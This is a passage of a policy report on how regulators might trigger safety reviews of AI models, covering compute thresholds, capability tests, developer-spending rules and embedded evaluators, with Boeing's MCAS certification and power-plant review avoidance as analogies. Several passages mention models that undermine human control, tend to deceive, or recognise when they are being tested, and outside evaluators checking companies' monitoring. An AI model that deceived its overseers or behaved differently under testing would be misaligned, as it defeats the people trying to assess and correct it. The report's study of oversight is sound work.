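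The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month inquiry and about 600,000 pages of records. In a finding quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, it describes a 2013 decision not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function". Boeing feared that doing so would raise costs and bring "a greater certification and training impact". An "authorized representative", a Boeing employee whom the FAA had allowed to do certification work on its behalf, agreed to the decision.

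Boeing had commercial reasons to make the change look small. The committee's summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo. According to AirlineGeeks' account of the findings, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, extra simulator training would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines whose pilots already flew the older 737. In the formula, V × T was large because the cost of presenting MCAS as new included training as well as delay. The chance of discovery was small because the people checking the description worked for Boeing.

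This is close to the predicted response of describing a change as minor, but it does not fully explain the crashes. The committee also blamed mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, pressure on the production line and weak oversight by the FAA. The FAA might still have approved MCAS if it had understood the system from the start. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. If they were right, the rules allowed a company to introduce a dangerous function without making its importance plain to the regulator.

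### How far the comparison carries

Software changes much faster than power plants or aircraft, so approval delays matter more. Bialek and colleagues report that permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. That wait is tolerable for a boiler that will run for decades. Anthropic released seven models in 2025, about seven weeks apart on average, and a developer releasing at that rate would produce about ten more models in 496 days. Because a delay of a few months can use up much of an AI model's commercial life, AI developers will probably be more tempted to avoid review.

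Changes to software are also harder to see than changes to power plants. The economists could study the plants because the government collected hourly emissions readings from their smokestacks and utilities reported their spending each year. A regulator outside Larkfield's data centre could not see the company fine-tune Lark or give it a memory, which lowers p unless the regulator has access to the company's records.

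An agency can keep staff at five frontier developers far more easily than at several hundred plants. It will also deal with the same people every few months, which gives them a reason to be honest. But a close relationship can also lead to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this had happened with Boeing, a single very large company that its regulator knew well.

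Another difference makes the power-plant record look too pessimistic as a forecast for AI. Owners of old plants worried far more about having to install scrubbers than about the paperwork. Cinergy, one of the utilities the government sued, agreed to spend $1.4 billion on pollution controls and only $8.5 million on fines. An AI review that ended in a report and a few extra safeguards would give developers much less to avoid. The comparison would be closer if the review could lead to a ban on the model.

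Neither case clearly supports replacing universal review with selected triggers. New Source Review and amended aircraft certificates both depend on someone deciding whether a change is big enough to matter, and so would a design-change trigger for AI. A rule that covered every change would avoid disputes over that decision, but it would be hard to keep in force because it would also cover every trivial repair, as the EPA found with its own definition. In August 2003 the agency tried to draw a clear line but went too far the other way, treating replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year. Bushnell and Wolfram judged that this practically eliminated the risk of a forced retrofit for existing plants. For AI, a vague trigger would lead to the same disputes over what is routine, and a trigger that relied on the developer's own description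 could repeat what happened with MCAS.

### Whether penalties change the result

Supporters of wider review can reply that governments set both the low chance of discovery and the modest fine that the calculation takes as fixed. If audits of Larkfield's training records raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 60 percent, the expected penalty would rise to $60 million, more than the $55 million cost of an 11-week wait. Tripling the fine would have the same effect.

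Protecting whistleblowers could be a less expensive way to detect unreviewed changes. Suppose 30 employees know about such a change, and legal protection gives each of them a 3 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 percent. The true figure would be lower, because colleagues have bosses, loyalties and a financial stake in common, so when one stays silent the others are more likely to as well. In the Boeing case, four authorised representatives knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee began its own inquiry into aviation safety after whistleblowers came forward in April 2019, when both aircraft had already crashed.

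There is good evidence that companies respond to a credible threat. Keohane and colleagues studied the period just before the 1999 lawsuits, when utilities knew that the EPA was preparing to act but not which plants it would choose. They used the history of 249 coal plants to estimate each plant's risk of being sued, then tracked monthly emissions at the oldest and dirtiest plants. A plant whose estimated risk was one standard deviation higher cut its emissions by about 10 percent as the suits approached, partly by burning coal with less sulphur. Plants that the government did sue had cut their emissions by an average of 18 percent from the period before the threat. The researchers found no such effect when they reran the analysis as if the threat had come in 1997, which makes coincidence less likely.

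Those last-minute cuts apparently reduced the plants' risk of being sued. Keohane and colleagues found that rising emissions made a lawsuit much more likely, using changes in electricity demand, which affect a plant's emissions for reasons unrelated to the lawsuits. A simple comparison of recent emissions and lawsuits misleadingly shows no link, because the plants in most danger of being sued had made the biggest cuts. Owners had therefore responded to what the regulator was watching, which was the pollution itself, so avoiding a lawsuit also meant cleaner air. If an AI regulator checked only whether forms arrived on time, developers would probably submit them on time but might not make their systems any safer.

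The benefits continued after the cases ended. The settlements eventually covered a third of the American coal-fired fleet, and Krumholz (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument*, found that they caused large falls in pollution. So a regulator that can find violations and order repairs can undo much of the damage from earlier avoidance, though in this case the first big wave of lawsuits came more than twenty years after the 1977 law.

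Penalties do less to stop companies from forgoing changes altogether. The fall in investment that Bushnell and Wolfram detected came in the years when enforcement was strictest. The formula would suggest this, because an owner who finds it too risky to make a change without review can still leave the plant alone. Similarly, a heavier fine makes Larkfield less likely to release its patch without review but gives it no new reason to submit the patch. To give it one, the regulator would have to make patch reviews quick and free, or impose a separate duty on developers to repair known faults, with a penalty for leaving them open.

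## Choosing what should trigger a review

A regulator that examines only some models needs a trigger that developers can't avoid by describing a change differently, as Boeing did with MCAS. The main candidates are training compute, tested capability, the number of users or type of use, and features of the developer such as its spending. They differ in how closely they track risk and in how early, cheaply and reliably anyone can measure them.

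| Trigger | Link to risk | Available before training ends? | Cost to measure | Can outsiders check it? | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rough | Yes, from the developer's plans | Very low | Yes, with chip suppliers' records | Developers with large training runs |
| Tested capability | Close | Only in part | High | Only with access to the model | Every developer that might have a dangerous model |
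| Users or type of use | Good for public products, poor for internal ones | No | Low for users, high for uses | Partly | Popular products, or the businesses using them |
| Developer's spending | Indirect | Yes | Low | Yes, from audited accounts | A few large companies |

### Compute as the first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument for training compute begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts data, falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, but criminals can use many of the same skills, such as finding flaws in software. Better models also attract more users, who come to depend on them, so a failure does more damage. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

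Their case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, and outsiders can check it, because a company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will also, other things being equal, end up with a weaker model. Avoiding the rule this way therefore lowers the risk, whereas playing down MCAS did not make the aircraft safer.

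Compute also tracks what a developer can afford. Lark's training run would take about 21 million hours on A100 chips at full rated speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $42 million, so a $280,000 review would add less than 1 percent to the cost. For a model trained with a thousandth of Lark's compute, the same review would cost almost seven times as much as the training.

Heim and Koessler agree that other measures follow risk more closely than compute does. They list direct estimates of risk, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw compute total for improvements in training methods. All three are much harder to measure, so they keep capability tests for the second stage. They suggest adding user numbers to catch the most widely used models. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

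Their proposal to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They chose this partly because fine-tuning used so little compute when they wrote, although they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Under their proposal, Larkfield's reinforcement-learning round would add nothing to Lark's total.

### Objections from Hooker, Cohere and Ball

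Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, published the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), draws heavily on it. According to the primer, thresholds work well where the measure has a clear relationship to the harm. For example, doctors use low birth weight to identify infants at risk, and aviation authorities set limits on the risk of collision with obstacles near airports. Compute is connected to harm only through capability, and the connection can fail either between compute and capability or between capability and harm.

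Developers can raise a model's capability without more compute by cleaning the training data, fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or finding a better architecture. Two equally capable models can also carry different risks because of their training data, the safety work done on them and where people use them. Cohere expects a compute rule to encourage developers to manage their compute totals instead of their risks, and to draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening.

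Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by size rather than training compute. Cohere shows that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often match or beat larger ones on a public leaderboard, but the smaller models may have been trained with more compute. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 0.4 trillion tokens takes 4.2 x 10^23.

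The general point still holds, since better data and fine-tuning do improve models at a fixed level of compute. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects the purpose of the threshold, which is to decide who must report and run tests. This answers the complaint about unnecessary scrutiny, since the first duties are light, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold. Cohere proposes adding other measures, letting the threshold change over time and defining FLOP counting more clearly. Heim and Koessler could accept all three.

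Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to compute thresholds on economic grounds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He argued that American banking law can apply stricter rules to bigger banks and work tolerably because banks want to grow anyway. In his view, every AI developer already wants to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

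Ball thought this left regulators with two poor options. If they kept raising the threshold to match the leading models, the rules would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it unchanged, cheaper chips would eventually bring much of the industry under the rules. Ball would have kept, at most, reporting duties for the largest training runs, and otherwise relied on existing law, voluntary technical standards and government guidance on testing.

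Developers economise on the compute they need for a given result, but not necessarily on the total they use. A company that halves the cost of training can build the same model for half the money or a better one for the same money, and the leading companies have mostly chosen the better model. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Ball's argument is stronger for the companies that follow. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 x 10^24 three years later, which is close to the total for the small model that Larkfield trained on Lark's outputs. The threshold could not stop the capability from spreading, but it would still be useful because the regulator would have seen the capability in large models first and had three years to prepare.

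Reasoning models have since added another difficulty. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1 and its successors do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on an answer. That uses inference compute, which a training threshold doesn't count. They also ask whether dozens of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

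People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about this too. In mid-2026, Joshua Achiam questioned FLOP-based rules and Yo Shavit defended them. Regulators could make progress on the general question by testing a random sample of models just below the compute threshold each year. If they kept finding dangerous capabilities, the FLOP-based filter would need replacing.

### The circularity in capability triggers

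It seems more natural to regulate models based on what they can do, and AI companies already claim to do this themselves. Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has surveyed the elements that companies' safety policies share. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has it. For example, if Lark could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, Larkfield's policy might require the company to strengthen its security and block such requests before release.

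A company can run its policy this way because it has already decided to test its models. A law that used the same threshold to decide which models must be tested would be circular, because somebody would have to evaluate Lark to find out whether it needed an evaluation. The regulator could avoid this by making every developer run the tests, but that would bring back the workload the trigger was supposed to reduce.

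Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. At that stage, there may be no definite answer to whether a model has such a property.

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to test. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that tests would reveal a dangerous capability, and that the law would then require $20 million of safeguards. Testing has an expected cost of $2.28 million, including the review itself. If the law applies only once somebody has found the capability, Larkfield can avoid that cost by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public now depends on the big developers for most of what it knows about these dangers.

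Even a company that checks carefully may not get a clear answer. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its own progress. In an August 2026 public report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

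METR then spent eleven weeks on a closer study, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other defensible methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. By contrast, an estimate of Lark's training compute could be wrong by half in either direction without moving the model across the European or the American compute threshold.

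Capability tests therefore work better at the second stage, once compute or another easily measured quantity has determined who must run them. They can also serve as a backstop. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it might be reasonable to regulate any developer, however small, whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, though they would draft such a rule cautiously. The rule would apply only after someone had noticed the danger.

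### Users and uses

The number of users is easy to count and is a good indicator of some risks. If a model gives bad medical advice once in a million conversations, the harm depends heavily on whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. But nobody knows the number before release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it. Larkfield's internal agents would barely count under this measure, since their only users are the company's own staff.

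A rule based on the type of use can instead burden large numbers of businesses that know little about how the models work. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI systems that made decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

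Those businesses could not have fixed the most serious problems anyway. A bank that uses a model for loan applications will probably not notice if training has left the model with a tendency to deceive people, and the bank may be deceived too. Rules on use still make sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring, where a labour regulator knows more than an AI regulator would. But they are a poor way to decide which new models deserve a safety review.

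### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models instead of trying to pick out the models themselves. Their sample law covers work intended to develop or train AI models on large and varied datasets so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

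The figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could count only spending on compute, or cover only companies that meet two thresholds, as California does with compute and revenue. They could also regulate all of a company's work once it has trained one model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see that as a sensible intermediate step, although it would bring back the difficulties of counting compute.

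The idea is based on a difference between drugs and banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's safe products can quickly become risky if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and can make a safe one dangerous through careless security or a bad update.

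This approach covers models that never reach the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model privately to make money on the financial markets. A rule that took effect at release would not cover that model, and a rule about the model's properties would not cover risks from the staff, strategies and other software around it. In another example, a company has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak model that has it. Each might pass a review alone, but the two together could be dangerous. Supervising the company can also cover things that examining a model would not reveal, such as whether the company protects valuable algorithms from theft and screens new employees for the risk of sabotage.

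An entity-based law would also make small updates easier to handle. Under a model-based law, a strict definition of "new" requires a filing for every minor adjustment, while a loose one lets important changes go unreported. An entity-based law would instead require a covered developer to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, and on how it had tested for them. Between reports, the developer would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

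Suppose Larkfield spends $1.5 billion a year on this work. Its safety patch would not need a separate filing. Its regular report would cover the small model trained on Lark's outputs, even though that model's training compute is below both thresholds. Larkfield should immediately disclose the reinforcement-learning round, because it will probably add capability, and the agents' internet access, because it adds risk. People could disagree in good faith about how to treat persistent memory.

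That disagreement shows the proposal's greatest weakness, which is that someone, usually the developer, must still judge which decisions are "major". A judgement about importance also went wrong in Boeing's certification. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that detecting and measuring risks will remain difficult, but argue that their approach at least removes the extra problem of defining a model. The regular reports also give some protection, because a developer that wrongly treats a change as minor has to account for its effects a few months later. However, a developer willing to lie could leave those effects out of both kinds of report.

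Companies might also try to avoid the trigger by dividing their research budget among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in other fields, such as banking, where they consider whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an attempt would be easy to spot. Ordinary accounting may cause more trouble, since a large technology company that buys chips for research, advertising and cloud customers has to decide how much of the cost to assign to general-purpose AI development. A fixed dollar threshold will also need updating as budgets grow, though probably less often than a compute threshold.

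The biggest gap in a $1 billion threshold is that it misses small developers. A start-up could train a copy of Larkfield's small model for about $5 million in chip time, at the price assumed earlier, and would never come near the threshold. Neither would someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be insufficient if cheap models could help people build biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. They mention strict limits on possessing and using such models, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new dangers would tend to appear in their models first.

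### Evaluators inside the company

Once the law has identified a company, the regulator needs a way to learn what the company is doing without relying entirely on the company's own reports. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access. The idea comes from banking, where regulators station examiners in the largest banks.

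Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while staff use a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to interview staff and see governance records and compute allocations, because examining one component can give a false picture of the whole company.

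METR had already tried a version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The exercise looked at how the companies used agents and was not tied to any particular release.

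Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would instead let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

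METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

The study of Anthropic's speed of progress shows what such access can produce. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Reviewing a single version could not have answered the study's question. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders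 have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own task.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They are investigating whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will write two public reports, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from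 conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring systems again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

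The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will start a six-week pilot in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant any extra access they request, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment. It may not publish anything about internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

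Transluce points out that this is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles, also published in September, in which OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

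Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects even the more generous arrangement at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for an accountant. Like embedded evaluators, Boeing's authorised representatives worked every day among the people whose work they were checking, though the parallel is not exact because the representatives were Boeing employees.

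Legislation could fix part of this by giving evaluators a right of access to covered developers, barring developers from choosing or dismissing them, and requiring that the regulator receive the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing full reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, along with "cooling-off" periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. None of these measures is standard yet. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

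Staffing is manageable if evaluators do not review every version in full. A team of six at each of five developers would need 30 people, compared with the 376 specialists required to review all 400 versions in full. Each team would have 312 working weeks a year, enough for six full reviews at the 48 weeks per review assumed earlier. It would have to choose which versions to review, but with much better information than a regulator reading notices. At Larkfield, the evaluators could leave the safety patch to automated tests and spend a month on the internal agents before anyone connected them to the internet.

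The evaluators could not order Larkfield to wait. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms give evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release, so a serious finding needs to trigger something else, such as a formal review by a regulator that has that power.

### Combining the triggers

Developer spending is the best basis for continuing supervision, because it covers internal models and changes that use no training compute. A compute threshold should supplement it, so that a company with a modest budget and one very large run, perhaps on borrowed chips, still has to report. Capability tests can then determine which safeguards apply. Small developers with dangerous models remain the hardest case, because a trigger based on capabilities covers them only after someone has noticed the danger.

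| Combination | Gap it covers | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, then capability tests | Large models that turn out to be harmless escape heavy duties | Capable models below the line; memory, tools and internet access |
| Compute threshold or number of users | Smaller models that become very popular | Internal models; anything dangerous before it becomes popular |
| Developer spending, with regular reports | Internal models, small updates and small models from large companies | Small developers; false or incomplete reports |
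| Developer spending, with embedded evaluators | Changes that the company describes as minor or leaves out | Small developers; evaluators without legal rights or power to stop a release |
| Developer spending or compute threshold | Very large training runs by companies with modest budgets | Cheap models from small developers |
| Any of these, with a capability backstop | Small developers whose models have shown a clear danger | Dangers that nobody has yet noticed |

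## Counting training compute and deciding where to draw the line

Lawmakers who use a compute threshold, either as the main filter or only as a supplement to one based on spending, have to choose a number and decide which computing counts towards it, and the counting rules can matter as much as the number.

### Estimating from the design or from the chips

The most detailed official counting rules so far are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers may use any reasonable method, and the annex describes two.

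In the first method, the developer uses the model's design to calculate how many operations one full training pass takes, then multiplies by the number of passes. For most language models, this reduces to the formula 6ND. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters (N) and 3.3 trillion training tokens (D), which gives 6 x (3.8 x 10^9) x (3.3 x 10^12), or about 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP.

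The shortcut leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The omitted compute, as a fraction of the 6ND figure, is roughly the number of tokens in the text divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). In a standard model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 percent for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 65 percent for texts of 128,000 tokens. A footnote in the guidelines gives a test for when the shortcut is safe to use, but the test compares the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, so practically every language model passes. A developer that trains heavily on long documents should count attention separately.

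The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips x seconds x rated speed x utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches during training. Suppose Larkfield trained Lark on 20,000 A100 chips, each rated at 3.12 x 10^14 FLOP per second, for 112 days, or 9.7 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. The total is 20,000 x (9.7 x 10^6) x (3.12 x 10^14) x 0.4, or 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP, the same as the 6ND figure.

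A company that rents out chips knows the first three numbers, so this method is useful for checking a developer's claim. Utilisation is harder to determine. If Larkfield's chips had averaged 30 percent, the same rental bill would correspond to only 1.8 x 10^25 FLOP. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can add a third to the chips' work. The Commission doesn't count this repeated work, so calculating Lark's total from the utilisation measured on the chips could overstate it by up to a third, giving 3.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

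The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. Lark is so far above 10^25 FLOP that this margin makes no difference. But a developer that reported 8 x 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 x 10^25 and still complied. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 x 10^24 and 1.4 x 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold.

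### What goes into the European total

The European Commission generally wants developers to count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses one model to write private training text for another, it counts the computing used to write that text, including any text it discards. For example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computing used to generate all 100.

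The annex does not name reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning covers the practice answers a model generates before each update. Counting the compute used to generate them can move a model across the line. For example, a model with 8.5 x 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a reinforcement-learning round one-fifth the size of Larkfield's has a total of 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP if only the weight updates are counted, and 1.01 x 10^25 FLOP if the generated answers are included.

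Developers leave several large items out of the count, including tests, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching their staff something. They also exclude training reward models, which score another model's answers, and training a parent model used in distillation. Leaving out tests is sensible because counting them would give developers a reason to test less.

For Larkfield, the count looks like this. The last three amounts are new assumptions.

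| Larkfield's computing | Counts towards 10^25? | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | 2.4 x 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | Yes | 6 x 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | Yes | 2 x 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: running the reference copy | Probably | 2 x 10^24 |
| Safety patch | Yes | 10^22 |
| Training a reward model | No | 4 x 10^23 |
| Failed pilot runs | No | 3 x 10^24 |
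| Safety tests | No | 10^23 |

The total is 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP. The safety patch is too small to change the rounded figure. Whether to count the reference copy is a matter of interpretation, because the annex excludes compute used to train auxiliary models but does not discuss compute used to run them. Without the reference copy, the total would be 3.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

The small model trained on Lark's outputs is a less obvious case. The 3 x 10^24 FLOP given earlier covers only its own training. If Lark generated all 20 trillion tokens of the training text, that took another 2 x (2 x 10^11) x (2 x 10^13), or 8 x 10^24 FLOP. The small model's European total would then be 1.1 x 10^25, just above the line. If Lark generated one token in ten and the rest came from the web, the total would be 3.8 x 10^24. From here on, we assume that Larkfield used this second mix. In both cases, the small model's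 total excludes the 3.4 x 10^25 FLOP that went into Lark, although much of the small model's skill comes from it.

The rule on synthetic data also has a loophole. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. Read literally, this would let a company publish text generated by its own model and exclude the compute used to generate it. Few companies are likely to try this, because it would give their competitors a valuable dataset.

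Training compute is easier to count for merged models. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute, and the Commission adds together the compute used to train each one. If Larkfield merged Lark with a separately trained model of 10^25 FLOP, the result would count as 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP. The annex does not cover merged models that share a base, but counting the base's compute once seems the only sensible reading.

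### The lines in force and whom they catch

The European Union has two lines that work differently. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, indicates that a model is "general-purpose" if it can also generate language or turn text into images or video. For this line, developers count only the computing that directly updated the model's parameters. The Commission chose the figure because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's comparison. But the smaller models behind that figure were research projects by universities and non-profits, and the Commission decided that the law should not cover models of that kind.

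A model can exceed the indicator and still fall outside the rules. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or only plays chess. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines.

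To rebut the presumption, Larkfield would have to prove that Lark's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It could not argue instead that its safeguards make Lark safe. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, so the standard rises every year while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. If the leading models now use around 10^27 FLOP, Lark used about a thirtieth as much, and Larkfield might well succeed. In that case, crossing the threshold would have required Larkfield to argue its case but would not have determined its final obligations.

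California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, set a threshold ten times higher than Europe's. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by switching number formats. The total covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute does not mention synthetic data, so a model trained on machine-written text could have a much lower total in California than in Europe.

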